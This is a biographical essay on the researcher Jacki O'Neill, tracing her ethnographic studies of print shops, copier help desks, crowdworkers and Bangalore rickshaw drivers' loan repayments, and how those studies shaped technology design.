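# Jacki O'Neill: a career from workplace ethnography to directing Microsoft Research Africa

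## Education in Manchester and the method she learned there

Jacki O'Neill is a British computer scientist who studies how people do their jobs and designs technology based on what she observes. She is best known as the founding director of Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi. In 2026 she won the Societal Impact Award of ACM SIGCHI, the main professional association for research on how people use computers. Her Microsoft Research staff profile, *Jacki O'Neill*, still listed her as director in Nairobi in September 2026. In October, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* that Microsoft was closing engineering at the centre that has housed the lab.

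### From Plymouth to a doctorate

Nearly everything on record about O'Neill's early years comes from her own accounts in two 2024 podcast interviews, on ACM ByteCast and Microsoft Research's *What's Your Story*. She grew up in Plymouth, a naval port in south-west England where the dockyard was the main employer of young working-class men. Many of those jobs disappeared during her childhood, and she counts the damage to the town as one of two experiences that shaped her research. The other was being unable to study computer science at school. Every pupil got a single lesson, which intrigued her, but the school owned one computer, so the subject was open only to children who had another at home, and she did not.

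She studied psychology at Manchester University instead and graduated into a recession. She stacked shelves, cooked, worked in a betting shop, and eventually found a job in libraries in some of the poorest parts of the city. The libraries were computerising, and her manager offered to fund a master's in library and information studies. She thought that degree would keep her in libraries for good, so she applied for computing courses on her own and won a funded place at Manchester. Very few such courses took social science graduates. Her thesis, supervised by the computer scientist Carole Goble, was on GRAIL, a Manchester-built language for modelling medical concepts. She loved the course but discovered that she did not want to sit in front of a screen all day. The jobs open to her afterwards were mostly in database management, which did not appeal to her either. A PhD would let her use both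 psychology and computing.

Her doctorate took about seven years, by her own estimate. She lectured, consulted now and then for the Co-op Bank and for usability firms, and lived so cheaply that two weeks of consulting paid for a term. She was under no pressure to finish until Xerox gave her a research job in Cambridge. The British Library's thesis catalogue places *An investigation into the support of on-line distributed event-based networking* (2002) at the University of Salford, next door to Manchester, although a listener to her interviews could easily assume that she took the doctorate at Manchester University too. In the thesis, which she has since called "very boring", she studied whether software could support networking events for businesspeople, at a time when web seminars had only just appeared.

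### The field she entered

Her doctorate belongs to two overlapping fields. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) studies how people work together and designs technology to support them. In *Work, Ethnography and System Design*, Bob Anderson (1997) traced the rise of CSCW to the replacement of mainframes with distributed machines and the merging of computing with telecommunications. Designers who had pictured one person at one workstation now had to consider groups. Companies had also spent huge sums on computers without any measurable gain in productivity, which made them more willing to try other approaches. Anderson, a sociologist, ran the Xerox laboratory in Cambridge that later hired O'Neill.

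Ethnography is research by watching and accompanying people in their own setting, as well as questioning them. Ethnomethodology is a narrower field, a branch of sociology that describes in close detail the methods people use to get ordinary activities done. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, wanted to explain the orderliness of social life by what people do on the spot to work out what is going on and what would be appropriate. He rejected the idea that they simply carry out the norms and roles they have learned. These methods are easiest to see in conversation. When two people misunderstand each other, one of them usually notices and corrects it within seconds, and neither thinks of this as a skill.

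Lucy Suchman brought the approach to computing in 1987 with *Plans and Situated Actions*, a book about people failing to operate a photocopier. The copier's designers thought its interface would spare users the usual problems of comprehension. The copier displayed messages about its state but could not detect how users understood them, so misunderstandings that a human helper would have caught went uncorrected. Anderson regards the book as pivotal in making designers curious about social science. O'Neill recalls that by the time she began her PhD, researchers were applying this ethnomethodological kind of ethnography across HCI and CSCW, and industrial laboratories were building all sorts of collaborative software.

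### From watching to designing

*Practically Accomplishing Participation*, a paper O'Neill wrote with David Martin of Lancaster University on the same subject as her thesis, shows most clearly how an observation led to a design decision. Martin and O'Neill began with face-to-face networking events, where people chatted, talked business, and made or renewed contacts. They then held six events online using commercial web-seminar software. They took the format from the Manchester Chamber of Commerce, with a short talk to attract guests and time for questions and discussion. Four to eight guests from around the world logged in to each event, most of them businesspeople who did not know each other. The researchers kept the text chats, transcribed the audio and took field notes on some of the participants.

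Martin and O'Neill then went through the record almost line by line. A guest called Robert logs in half an hour early. The screen lists another guest as present, but Robert types a message asking whether anyone is there, gets no answer and leaves. Evidently he takes the list to show who has logged in, not who is paying attention. Another guest, Evan, greets the presenter, whose name is missing from his list, presumably because the slides are moving and somebody must be moving them. Martin and O'Neill conclude from moments like these that people establish their presence online together, through visible activity, and that the software's list is only a starting point.

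Guests had to do the same sort of work when the technology broke down. In the fourth event the software crashed for everyone, and one guest also had a fault in her own audio. Guests described their problems and asked what the others could see and hear until they knew which faults they shared. Silence also confused them. One guest whose sound was working asked whether she should be hearing something, because nobody was speaking and the screen gave no sign either way. All this took up so much of the conversation that little was left for networking.

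The proposals for design follow from these troubles one by one:

- Guests could not tell a quiet system from a broken one, so the software should display whether the audio, slides and chat are each working.
- They could not tell a local fault from a general one, so somebody should oversee the event with technical information on everyone's connection. The facilitator knew only what guests reported.
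- A crash could take away the very chat they needed to discuss the crash, so they should have a small, separate tool that keeps running.
- They lost track when slides or windows changed by themselves, so they should control these where possible. In the sixth event guests could page through the slides on their own, and they liked it.

Six small events are limited evidence, and O'Neill seems to have taken part herself, since the facilitator appears in one transcript as "jackio". She and Martin did not build and test their proposals in the paper. They had also staged the events, whereas ethnomethodologists normally study activity that would have happened anyway. They argue that a new technology brings new practices, so a researcher who wants to see them early has to set something up. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether paying customers would have worked as hard as these guests did to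 keep things going, a question they raise themselves.

O'Neill does not think that interviews could replace this. She conducts plenty of them, and told ACM ByteCast that they give a sense of people's biggest challenges. But many difficulties are so routine that the person who has them would never think to report them, and they come to light only when somebody else is there watching. Robert is a decent illustration. It is hard to imagine him mentioning, a week later, that he had typed a question to an empty room. (Print shops would later give her a more expensive example.)

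### The quarrel with workflow systems

A workflow system is software that prescribes the order and form in which workers carry out their tasks. Such systems were new when O'Neill was a doctoral student, and she has criticised them ever since. She told ACM ByteCast that their designers build in outdated management theories about how to control workers and make sure they do the right thing. The designers start from the organisation's view of a job, or from what managers believe workers do, and the workers often don't use the system. She makes the same criticism of crowdsourcing and the platform economy.

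According to Martin and O'Neill, engineers usually design from abstract descriptions of how information moves through an organisation. These descriptions are useful, but they leave out much of how people get the work done, so a system built on them may fit the work badly.

Anderson gives an example of this in *Representations and Requirements*. His colleague Richard Harper spent time with a team of designers who relied on email but insisted on a signature on paper for every decision. They needed the signatures because the company often dissolved teams and formed new ones, and incoming managers rarely felt bound by what their predecessors had agreed. Electronic documents also tended to "disappear" when somebody needed more time. Anyone charting the flow of information would see the paper as a duplicate to be removed, but Anderson advised designers that "brokenness is in the eye of the beholder".

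Cases like this make O'Neill's explanation plausible, but they don't show how common the problem was. She gives no figures for how many workflow systems failed, or for how many failed because of the theory of management built into them rather than for other reasons, such as being slow or badly written.

### What ethnography gives to design

Anderson shared much of this outlook but was unhappy with how designers used ethnography. In 1994 he complained that they had mistaken it for a way of collecting data. They were dissatisfied with requirements capture, the stage of a project at which engineers establish what a system has to do, and they wanted access to what users know about their own work. Anderson didn't object to that, but he thought it required only modest social skills, time and some patience, not ethnography. He thought ethnographers' contribution was analysis, in which they compare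 something familiar with something strange and find a pattern that holds for both.

Anderson deliberately uses an odd example. Wendy Mackay had studied how people in a research laboratory shared files that customised their software. Programmers wrote most of the files, and helpful intermediaries passed them on to colleagues who had neither the time nor the knowledge to make their own. Anderson compares this with Claude Lévi-Strauss's account of marriage among the Bororo, an Amazonian people, and treats both as systems of gift exchange. The comparison doesn't produce a list of requirements, but a designer who accepts it might think twice about a tool that measures and charges for each shared file.

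The objection does apply to some of O'Neill's early work. Her thesis subtitle, "ethnomethodological analysis and requirements elicitation", joins two things that Anderson wanted to keep apart. A patient observer with no training in sociology could also have made some of the networking paper's suggestions, such as a message telling users that they have lost the server and need to reboot. In a 1995 passage that Anderson quotes, Plowman, Rogers and Ramage complained that CSCW papers tended to end with very general or half-intuitive recommendations.

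Patience alone probably would not have produced the paper's main idea, though. Martin and O'Neill expect online meetings to keep failing in small ways for the foreseeable future, so they want designers to help people find out what has failed and for whom. An engineer who read about the same crashes would try to prevent them. Anderson hoped ethnographers would lead designers to question the problem in front of them in this way.

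### Power and gender

Another worry about the method is that close description of mundane work passes over power and gender. O'Neill largely accepts this, but defends the method by pointing to the purpose of the research. She told ACM ByteCast that sociologists often look at really big things, such as power and gender, and she agrees that these matter. But somebody who designs technology for people at work has to understand in great detail how they do their jobs.

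Martin and O'Neill follow that rule strictly in the networking study. They state that they are examining only what makes people able to participate at all, not whether some participate more or better than others. A researcher who wanted to know whose voice counts at a business event, and whether women get the same hearing as men, would have to go beyond their study.

This position is hard to maintain because O'Neill's criticism of workflow systems is itself about power. Managers' ideas shape software that other people have to work with. She answers that an ethnographer must take the perspective of the people doing the work, and that this "automatically" leads to technology that helps them do it well. "Automatically" is too strong, because an employer could use a detailed account of how staff really work either to support them or to supervise them more tightly.

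In 1997, Anderson discussed the argument, made by Suchman and others, that whoever designs a technology also designs relations between people, so designers cannot avoid choosing whose values will prevail. Suchman also reflected on what this means for a researcher at a large multinational, who has to weigh the company's interests against the users'. Anderson found these questions hard and did not think taking a side would resolve them. He suspected that designers' commitments come from their general outlook, whether or not they draw on ethnography.

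O'Neill's account of herself fits that suspicion rather well. When she explains why she wants good work for more than a privileged few, she talks about the lost jobs in Plymouth and the deprivation she saw in Manchester. She had to defend that commitment repeatedly when she later studied call centres for Xerox.

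## Workplace studies at Xerox in Cambridge and Grenoble

### Two laboratories

O'Neill was excited to join Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, then directed by Graham Button, an ethnomethodologist well known in computing. Xerox closed the lab within six months of her arrival and offered her a post at its French laboratory, Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) in Grenoble. She divided her time between the two countries for a while before moving to France. The Grenoble lab is separate from PARC, Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, though her interviewer on Microsoft Research's podcast calls it "Xerox PARC".

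The date of the closure is uncertain. Szymanski and Whalen's *Making Work Visible* links it to Xerox's financial problems in 1993, but that date can't be right for O'Neill, who joined while finishing a thesis dated 2002. Xerox was also losing money in 2000, according to an interview in ABC News' *Xerox's Research Arm Now a Business, Execs Say*, so a closure in about 2001 or 2002 seems more likely.

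By July 2003 she, Button and two others had written a Work Practice Consultancy Toolkit, available from XRCE. Xerox researchers later built on it to train the company's consultants and Fujitsu engineers to do this kind of fieldwork. The Grenoble lab's successor lists a workshop paper on troubleshooting by Tolmie, O'Neill and colleagues (2004). *The Practical Indispensability of Articulation Work to Immediate and Remote Help-giving* (Crabtree, O'Neill and colleagues, 2006) gives XRCE as her address.

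### Why nobody used colour management

O'Neill still uses her study of colour printing to explain why she watches people work. According to the book chapter *Seeing the Right Color* (2012), the study began after Xerox's customers complained that, although its digital presses could print excellent colour, getting it could take a lot of work on both the document and the printer. Customers buy digital presses to print short runs quickly and cheaply, so the extra work undercut the reason for buying one. Nobody at Xerox knew what was causing the problem.

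In theory, the industry had already solved the problem with colour management, the standard technical system for translating colours between devices. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, while a press uses cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink or toner, and different devices can produce different ranges of colour. Each file carries a profile that specifies how to interpret its colour values. Software uses the profile to convert those values into a device-independent colour space, then converts them again for the next screen or press. If everyone in the chain follows the procedure, the print should look as much like the screen as the two media allow.

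*Asymmetrical collaboration in print shop-customer relationships* (O'Neill, Martin and colleagues, 2007) describes about three months of observation at four commercial print shops and two printer-testing sites in Europe and the United States. The team included Geoffrey Woolfe, a colour specialist from Xerox's laboratory in Webster, New York. No one at any of the six sites handled a file the way colour management requires. Most files arrived without a colour profile, and operators discarded the profiles that did arrive because they didn't trust them.

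Operators corrected the colours by hand instead, with tools that engineers had designed for other purposes. One of these was the emulation, a setting that converts every colour in a file at once. Operators used emulations to make a print look better, but if the first one failed, they could tell little from the result about which to try next. The staff of one testing site tried as many as seven on a single job. The researchers never saw a commercial shop try more than three, since each proof used materials and press time.

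One customer sent an interior design catalogue as "ready to print", so the price included no corrections, along with a paper proof to match. At first a pink background printed much too pale. An emulation called Euroscale fixed the pictures but weakened the rich black of the covers. The operator found a setting that exempted pure black from the conversion, which improved the covers but made a small logo with its own black background stand out against them. The shop finally kept the good pictures and accepted the poorer black. At an American shop, an operator had to print an advertisement showing people with a tray of biscuits. Getting the biscuits right made the faces too pink, and getting the faces right made the biscuits too yellow. Both contained the same percentage of yellow and the tools worked only on the whole page, so the operator settled for a print in which neither was ideal.

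Customers saw little of this work and often didn't pay for it. One print shop reprinted a whole job at a loss because the customer, a maker of paper machinery, objected to a yellow tinge on its white paper rolls. The customer had made the tinge worse by choosing the wrong colour space, but the shop wanted more business from this new client. Another shop spent a couple of months agreeing exact colours with a group of solicitors who sold houses. This made the colours of their logos and borders consistent, but didn't improve the photographs of the houses.

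### Judging colour by eye

The problems started before files reached the print shops, so the researchers also visited the people who made the files. *'Colour, it's just a constant problem'* (Martin, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) reports on visits of two days to three weeks to design agencies and print shops. The researchers found no properly colour-managed workflow anywhere, even in a fine art museum. Photographers were the most likely to manage colour, probably because fewer people handle their files and they want to preserve the colours the camera recorded.

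Designers cared about colour and had their own ways of controlling it. They chose from books of printed Pantone samples and kept to palettes that had printed well before. For a plumbing-parts catalogue, one picked pure cyan, which a press can print consistently because it needs no mixing. When a customer wanted a particular jade green for boxes of curry spices, her designers sent her to the print shop to work out the ink mixture. In all these cases, people could compare the result with something they had already seen. Colour management required designers to reason about profiles and encodings, which few of them understood in any depth. This mismatch is the main point of *Colour management is a socio-technical problem* (2008), which O'Neill co-wrote for the main CSCW conference.

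Users can often work around the workflow systems that O'Neill had criticised since her doctorate, but they can't work around colour management, because some conversion takes place whatever they do. One British design house had left its software on a North American default. Another had switched colour management off, but the software still altered the colour values in its files.

The evidence that people rarely used the system is strong, coming from colleagues in the United States, Xerox's market research and an earlier outside study of the printing industry. The explanation is less settled. Martin and colleagues write that practitioners lacked the knowledge, the desire or the resources to use it properly, and each would call for a different remedy. For example, a firm short of knowledge could hire an expert, but the researchers leave open whether the gain would cover the cost. They preferred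 to add software between the user and the colour system that would aim for "good enough" colour and catch correctable faults before printing. They had begun a prototype in 2008.

### Adjusting colour in words

O'Neill told ACM ByteCast that her team took some of Xerox's colour technologists into the field, and that one of them remarked that ten years' work on a better algorithm had been the wrong thing to do if nobody could use it. The technologists then worked on letting people adjust colour in ordinary language.

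She doesn't name the technologist, but Woolfe fits the description well. Computerworld's *Xerox technology responds to 'colorful' language* covered a prototype of his that accepted instructions such as "slightly less yellow" or "make the background carnation pink". The prototype used a dictionary of 267 colour names and converted each phrase into the numbers a printer needs. Woolfe found this hard because colour words vary with culture and profession, and the boundaries between named colours are fuzzy. Xerox later included a version, Colour By Words, in its Phaser 7500 printer.

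The operator with the biscuits needed more or less this kind of tool, one that could warm the skin tones in a picture without changing anything else. But Woolfe presented his prototype mainly as help for untrained office workers, who might use it instead of hiring a graphics professional or a printer, according to Computerworld. It is unclear whether the print shops whose complaints had started the research benefited much from it. Computerworld doesn't mention the fieldwork, so the evidence linking it to the prototype is O'Neill's recollection and Woolfe's part in the print-shop study.

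### Calls about broken copiers

Her other long project at XRCE was about people who phone for help with a printer or photocopier. *Designing Technology as an Embedded Resource for Troubleshooting* (2008), which she wrote with Castellani, Grasso and others, draws on three weeks of observation at a European call centre. The organisation wanted to send out fewer engineers. It wanted customers to search an online database of faults first and phone only if that failed, with an engineer visiting as a last resort.

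Copiers usually stand in shared spaces and phones on people's desks, so the phone was rarely near the machine. Callers walked back and forth, passed instructions along a chain of colleagues or refused to troubleshoot. The operators could not see what the caller was doing. Some mimed the actions as they described them. The call centre had one of each model, so others went over to the matching machine, but it didn't have the fault, and callers still got confused about which door to open or what something was to the left of.

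Operators also often had to translate between callers and the database. A caller might say that the machine was "chewing up the paper", and the operator had to put this into the database's technical terms, then explain the answer in words the caller could follow. Useful facts about the machine's history came out by accident, for instance when somebody mentioned that an engineer had been there the week before.

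In *Representations can be good enough* (2005), O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues proposed a picture of the machine, linked to the real one and visible to both the caller and the operator. If the caller opened a door, the door in the picture would open too, and the operator could point to a part instead of describing where it was. They decided against video, though it seems the obvious remedy, because it introduces new problems of interaction. The picture leaves out most of what a camera would record but includes what the two people need to talk about.

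Castellani and colleagues moved the database onto the copier's touchscreen for customers trying to fix the fault alone. Someone who typed "ca" would see phrases from the database, such as "install cartridge", and so learn its vocabulary while typing less. Another feature, which helped people narrow a search, had seemed useful on the web, but people at the copier saw it and ignored it.

The move also created a problem that the website had not had. Once help appeared on the machine's own screen, people assumed that it took account of which doors were open and which parts the machine had, although the database was really on a distant server. The researchers therefore designed a way to feed the machine's settings and recent history into the search, and built part of it. A record of what earlier users had already tried, to spare the next person the same failed repair, remained a proof of concept.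 (None of this works if the broken part is the screen, as they acknowledge.)

### Could the company remove the agents?

O'Neill returned to call centres in an article for XRCE's twentieth anniversary. Her account, which closely resembles the copier study, describes a customer service company that put its agents' resources online in the hope of removing "the middleman". Customers who searched alone often failed to recognise the right answer when they saw it. Agents could show a caller why the same answer applied, and also persuaded reluctant callers to attempt a repair. She reports that the company realised it could not simply remove the agents.

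She gives no figures for how many faults customers fixed with and without an agent, so her account doesn't rule out managing with fewer agents. The copier project was partly an attempt to manage without them, as Castellani and colleagues wanted to provide the important features of an expert's help where there was no expert. This complicates O'Neill's view that taking the workers' perspective automatically leads to technology that supports them. The researchers had described the agents' skills with great care and respect, and the description was useful to an employer that hoped to need those skills less often.

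Part of the article is also out of date. O'Neill wrote that even low-skilled workers do interpretive work that is "almost impossible for systems to replicate". Language models can now easily turn a vague complaint about chewed paper into technical terms. In 2024, she said on Microsoft Research's podcast that such models had suddenly made possible many kinds of interaction HCI researchers had long wanted.

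Her argument against rigid procedures holds up better, since it doesn't depend on what computers can do. She compared two government services, each with a call centre and a processing centre. In one, the two teams shared a building, and staff could bypass the official workflow and talk to each other when a vulnerable person needed a benefit quickly. In the other, the teams worked in different places and could use only official channels. That call centre could not answer many queries, and someone had to follow up complaints full-time, most of them avoidable. The services may have differed in other ways too, but the lack of direct conversation between the teams clearly caused problems.

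### The prize-winning help desk

The linked picture of the copier eventually became a working system. In *From ethnographic study to mixed reality*, O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues describe how they designed and tested a version built around a shared three-dimensional model. Xerox announced a virtual help desk that appears to be the same system. A customer presses "Help" on the machine. When an agent takes the call, the same model appears on both their screens while the agent's system gathers data on the machine's condition. Xerox credited XRCE's ethnographers with studying how customers reacted to faults and what they phoned about.

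According to O'Neill's Microsoft Research staff profile, one of the products her research influenced, a remote troubleshooting system, won a Wall Street Journal award for technology innovation. Xerox at least partly confirmed this in a release listing honours from around 2011, where it wrote that the newspaper had "recognized" the Virtual Help Desk, which could mean that it won or was a runner-up.

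There is less support for calling the system a product. Xerox described the help desk in its announcement as a prototype and a research project, and said only that it "promises" to reduce interruptions for office workers. Xerox also mentioned a related product, the Online Support Assistant on the WorkCentre 7500 series, which gave customers instant access to online support. The assistant was similar to the touchscreen database that Castellani and colleagues had designed, and some of the troubleshooting research may have reached customers through it.

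### India and the crowdworkers

When O'Neill heard that Xerox was opening a laboratory in India, she offered her boss her help, without knowing what she might do there. She told ACM ByteCast that she spent a couple of months in Chennai in 2009 and five months in Bangalore in 2011, but on Microsoft Research's podcast she said the stays lasted one month and three months. By her own account, she also set up the Indian lab's ethnographic research team.

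In India, after years of studying call centres and photocopiers in Europe, O'Neill studied social enterprises and many other kinds of business, and she loved it. At Xerox in Europe she had constantly had to defend wanting to improve call-centre workers' jobs to people who thought the research should be about efficiency. She argued that people with better work are happier and do it better, so everyone benefits. In India nobody asked why she wanted to make life better for people on low incomes.

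In 2011 she also began to study crowdwork, in which clients hand out small paid tasks online to many dispersed workers. In the anniversary article she used it as an example of good design, describing how people mark the wing and beak in a photograph of a bird and a computer then identifies the species, a job neither could do alone. She did not discuss what the people earn.

Pay was central to *Being a Turker* (2014), which she wrote with David Martin, Benjamin Hanrahan and Neha Gupta. They analysed public posts on Turker Nation, a forum for people who work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowdwork site. Forum members treated the tasks as a job and spent much of their time there working out which ones paid enough to be worth doing. Mechanical Turk's clients, called requesters, could reject finished work without paying for it, and a rejection lowered the approval rating that determined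 which tasks a worker could take later. So members warned each other about bad requesters and recommended fair ones. The researchers concluded that much of what these workers do is invisible to requesters, and they wanted designers to support the workers and improve relations between the two sides.

Forum posts show what workers tell each other when no researcher is asking, but they show little about workers who never join a forum or who try the site for a week and give up. Gupta led a companion study, *Turk-Life in India* (2014), for which the team did fieldwork with workers in India, the site's second-largest workforce after the United States. It describes how they protected their reputations on the site and fitted the tasks around the rest of their lives, and how the site's design affected both.

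## Loans, drivers and digital work at Microsoft Research India

### Joining the Bangalore group

After her stays in India for Xerox, O'Neill wanted to carry on doing research there. She applied to the Technology for Emerging Markets group at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore, which she described to ACM ByteCast as "pretty much the best in the world" at ICT4D. The abbreviation stands for information and communication technologies for development, and the field covers research on computing for low-income communities. She also had Africa in mind. She has family connections to the continent, Microsoft already ran a programme for start-ups there, and she thought other opportunities might follow. (In the end she proposed the African lab herself.)

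O'Neill joined Microsoft Research India in about 2014. Microsoft Research introduced her in 2024 as having spent a decade at the company, beginning in India. Her staff profile lists her rank in India as principal researcher, though she may not have started at that rank.

O'Neill first joined projects that colleagues had already begun. One was MEC, an online platform meant to bring the benefits of massive open online courses to Indian colleges. The country's top colleges are excellent, but most students go to others, where the teaching varies a lot. The researchers hoped that teachers would combine online material with their own classes, an approach called blended learning. O'Neill recalls that helping teachers this way was very hard, and that students ended up using the platform to teach themselves. She doesn't say how many did so or how much they learned.

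She also studied KrishiPustak, a social network that her colleague Indrani Medhi Thies had built for farmers with little or no ability to read. O'Neill calls it "Facebook for Farmers". Its screens had no text, an idea her team later borrowed for rickshaw drivers.

### How a driver buys his rickshaw

O'Neill spent about five years working with the drivers of Bangalore's auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis she took around the city. She told Microsoft Research's podcast that a researcher first has to convince a local organisation that the work will be useful to it, and that people who trust the organisation will then talk to the researcher. She first met the drivers through an organisation that worked to empower their wives.

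Most drivers in India rent their vehicles. Banks rarely lend to them, because they have no credit history and often default. Three Wheels United, a for-profit company with a social mission, guaranteed bank loans for drivers and managed the repayments. A rickshaw cost around 150,000 rupees, then about 2,000 euros. Drivers repaid roughly 200 rupees a day, about what they would have paid in rent.

O'Neill, Dhareshwar and Muralidhar (2017), in *Working Digital Money into a Cash Economy*, describe how this worked in 2015. The bank lent the money for five years, but drivers agreed to repay it in three, so a driver could miss some payments without falling behind with the bank. Most also took out a smaller 18-month loan because they couldn't raise the whole deposit. A finance manager divided each payment by hand into four "buckets": the main loan, the deposit loan, locked savings and the company's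 fees. As most drivers were underpaying, the manager topped up whichever loan was closest to going bad.

Three non-governmental organisations collected the payments. One sent women from the drivers' neighbourhoods door to door. It also worked with the drivers' wives, so it is probably the organisation O'Neill remembers. Another let drivers drop into its office, and the third held a two-hour session every Sunday.

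### Cash and mobile money

Collecting cash was slow, risky and expensive, and Three Wheels United wasn't breaking even. The organisation with the drop-in office had begun to accept Airtel Money, a mobile payment service that works on basic phones. The company wanted to know what would happen if many more drivers used it, and O'Neill and her co-authors set out to compare it with cash.

The researchers interviewed 33 drivers, of whom 20 paid in cash, 12 by Airtel Money and one by cheque. Five had never been to school. They also went on collection rounds, sat in on payment sessions and followed the paperwork through the back offices.

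Drivers who had never tried Airtel Money thought it would be too difficult. Many couldn't read, the menus were in English, and they worried about sending money to the wrong person. Those who tried it mostly managed. The organisation had trained them and saved the right number in their phones, so a driver only had to call it, enter an amount, press 1 to confirm and type a PIN. One man who couldn't read or write said he had learned it in a day.

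The bigger problem was getting money onto the phone. Drivers earned cash, so they had to hand it over at a recharge centre. Airtel had fewer than 20 of its own centres in the city, and small shops rarely offered the service because the commission was low. A driver could not stop at a centre with a passenger on board, and it might have closed by the time he finished work. One driver liked being able to pay at traffic lights, but said he had missed payments because the centre was shut and he then spent part of the money before the next day. All but one of the users paid in everything they had just topped up, so being able to pay "anytime, anywhere" was of little use to them.

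Cash also brought drivers face to face with a collector, and O'Neill and colleagues consider this the most important difference. Collectors did much more than take money. They asked for explanations, gave advice and judged who was really in trouble. When one driver held out a 500-rupee note and asked to pay only 300, the collector, Zoharin, refused to give him change because he was already behind. She told another that he had to pay because the researchers were following her and would think she wasn't doing her job. (That is an awkward moment for an ethnographer, whose presence had become a means of getting money out of a poor man.)

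Mobile payments weakened this contact. The collector at the drop-in office got a full list of Airtel payments only once a month. By then, her counterpart at the Sunday sessions would have visited the home of any driver who had missed three weeks.

O'Neill and colleagues did not compare how much cash and Airtel drivers repaid, so the 2017 study can't show whether the meetings kept people out of arrears. *Prayana* (Mehra, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018), which O'Neill co-wrote, provides better evidence, from a change the researchers had not planned. In late 2016, banks persuaded about 100 drivers to leave the scheme and pay them directly, which let the drivers spread the loan over five years and pay less each time. Six months later, 70% of them had made one payment or none, while those who stayed were paying at least monthly. Drivers who were short of money had the most reason to leave, which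 may account for part of the gap, but it is still hard to explain why so many stopped altogether when their payments had just become smaller. The collectors' success was limited, though, as 167 of the 203 drivers then in the scheme were in arrears.

### An app to explain the debt

Drivers badly wanted to know how much they still owed. One had been paying for almost two years and had no idea. To find out, drivers had to go to the bank or the company's office, which meant spending money on fuel and losing fares. Three Wheels United had tried printing monthly statements, but some collectors couldn't understand the figures, and the statements were often out of date by the time they reached the driver.

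Mehra and colleagues designed a phone app, Prayana, to provide this information. The name means "journey" in Kannada, the main local language. Few drivers owned smartphones, so collectors would carry the app and go through it with each driver as he paid. The researchers preferred this anyway, because a driver deciding whether to underpay could see the consequences at once and have the collector explain them.

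The main screen showed recent payments in green if they were correct and on time, and in red if they weren't. Drivers understood this immediately. The first version of the loan buckets confused them because savings went up while debts went down, so the team tried several alternatives. Drivers liked a row of blocks, one for each month, because they could count the months that remained.

Another screen was a nudge, meant to steer people towards a choice without forcing them. It began as a 30-second animation of a rickshaw on a road, showing what would happen if the driver paid the same as now, the correct amount, or extra. Drivers found it too long and said they couldn't possibly pay extra. The team replaced it with a slider that showed when the driver would own his rickshaw if he kept paying the same as now and if he paid the correct amount. Drivers who kept up their payments could also score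 fours, sixes and hat-tricks, as in cricket, and this was popular.

Across two rounds, 12 drivers commented on the designs, and collectors and other field staff took part in four workshops. In a final test, two collectors used the app with five drivers and their real loan data. Three of the five learned that they would finish paying later than they had thought. This tiny test checked whether people understood the screens, and it could not show whether understanding them would lead anyone to pay more. Mehra and colleagues won a "Best of India" award for the paper at the IndiaHCI conference in 2018.

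### The first two months

In *Digitizing Monetary Ecologies* (2018), Muralidhar, Bossen and colleagues, again including O'Neill, studied what happened when collectors began using Prayana in October 2017. Beforehand, they surveyed 143 of the roughly 200 drivers. Srihari Hulikal Muralidhar then spent ten days with the five collectors, who by then worked directly for Three Wheels United.

The back office could now see payments and missed payments as collectors recorded them, a clear improvement on scattered spreadsheets and paper. But collectors avoided the screen showing how much a driver still owed, although this was the information drivers most wanted. Its figures changed only after the cash had reached the bank and the office had divided it among the buckets, so a driver who had just paid would see an old balance. "They will lose their trust in us," one collector said. One driver's payment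 history omitted a lump sum of 54,000 rupees he had paid before the launch, though the office had deducted it from his debt. Another collector's phone showed him holding more than 240,000 rupees when he had about 12,000 at most. He had sent his bank receipts by WhatsApp, as before, so the app had never reset the total.

The PIN didn't work as the designers intended either. Each driver was supposed to enter his own to prove he was present when the collector recorded the payment, but drivers read their PINs aloud for collectors to type. If a wife or child paid, they usually didn't know the PIN, and a new one would go to the driver's phone. Collectors wrote these payments on paper and entered them in the app later, after phoning the driver for his PIN.

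Some of these problems arose because the app was new, and Muralidhar and colleagues reasonably point out that it exposed errors that the old records had hidden. The payment schedule is harder to excuse. Managers wanted drivers to pay weekly, so the app asked for a day of the week, although 103 of the 143 drivers surveyed paid monthly. Collectors picked a day at random, and the app then reminded them to call people who had no payment due. Also, only the back office could correct the collectors' lists of drivers.

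O'Neill had spent years criticising software that builds in managers' ideas of how a job should go. She and her co-authors had written that Prayana should increase its users' ability to act and should not replace the collectors. They kept to the second aim, but on the first they partly repeated the mistake she had criticised, even after fieldwork and six workshops. Muralidhar and colleagues acknowledge that control moved towards the back office and propose letting collectors send corrections from the app. They also suggest showing drivers a single total instead of separate buckets, which would give them less information but could be up to date.

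The study covers too short a period to show whether drivers repaid more. The team was also developing a version for drivers' own phones. According to the research blog DIODE, the team switched this version from a smartphone app to a chat interface.

### Ola and control over money

Some of the drivers in the loan study also worked through Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company similar to Uber. In 2016, O'Neill and seven co-authors presented an ethnographic study of this work at CHI, the largest HCI conference. They described how Bangalore drivers' working practices changed when passengers could find them through an app, and concluded that Ola did little to reduce the uncertainty of a driver's day. For many drivers, Ola was also their first experience of the internet. The Ola drivers in the loan study used locked phones supplied by the company and went online only for their Ola work.

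Ola paid part of the drivers' earnings digitally into their bank accounts. They could not easily move this money to Airtel Money to repay their loans, so they withdrew it as cash. The drivers had what campaigners for financial inclusion ask for: bank accounts, a loan from a mainstream bank and digital income. Yet although all 33 drivers in the loan study had a bank account, only 16 used it actively. One said that banking was not difficult but would be "a lot simpler if one has some money".

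Muralidhar, Bossen and O'Neill (2019), in *Rethinking Financial Inclusion*, turn this into a general argument, using Bangalore drivers and Ola as their case. Governments and development agencies usually treat inclusion as access, counting anyone with an account as included. The researchers agree that access is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. They want to add autonomy (people's control over their own money) and affordances (what a particular form of money allows people to do). For instance, cash buys fuel anywhere, while a card payment at a petrol station can carry a fee, and Indian banks limit free withdrawals from cash machines. Ola's drivers could see their digital earnings more clearly once the company had paid them, but they depended on it to pay and didn't fully trust it.

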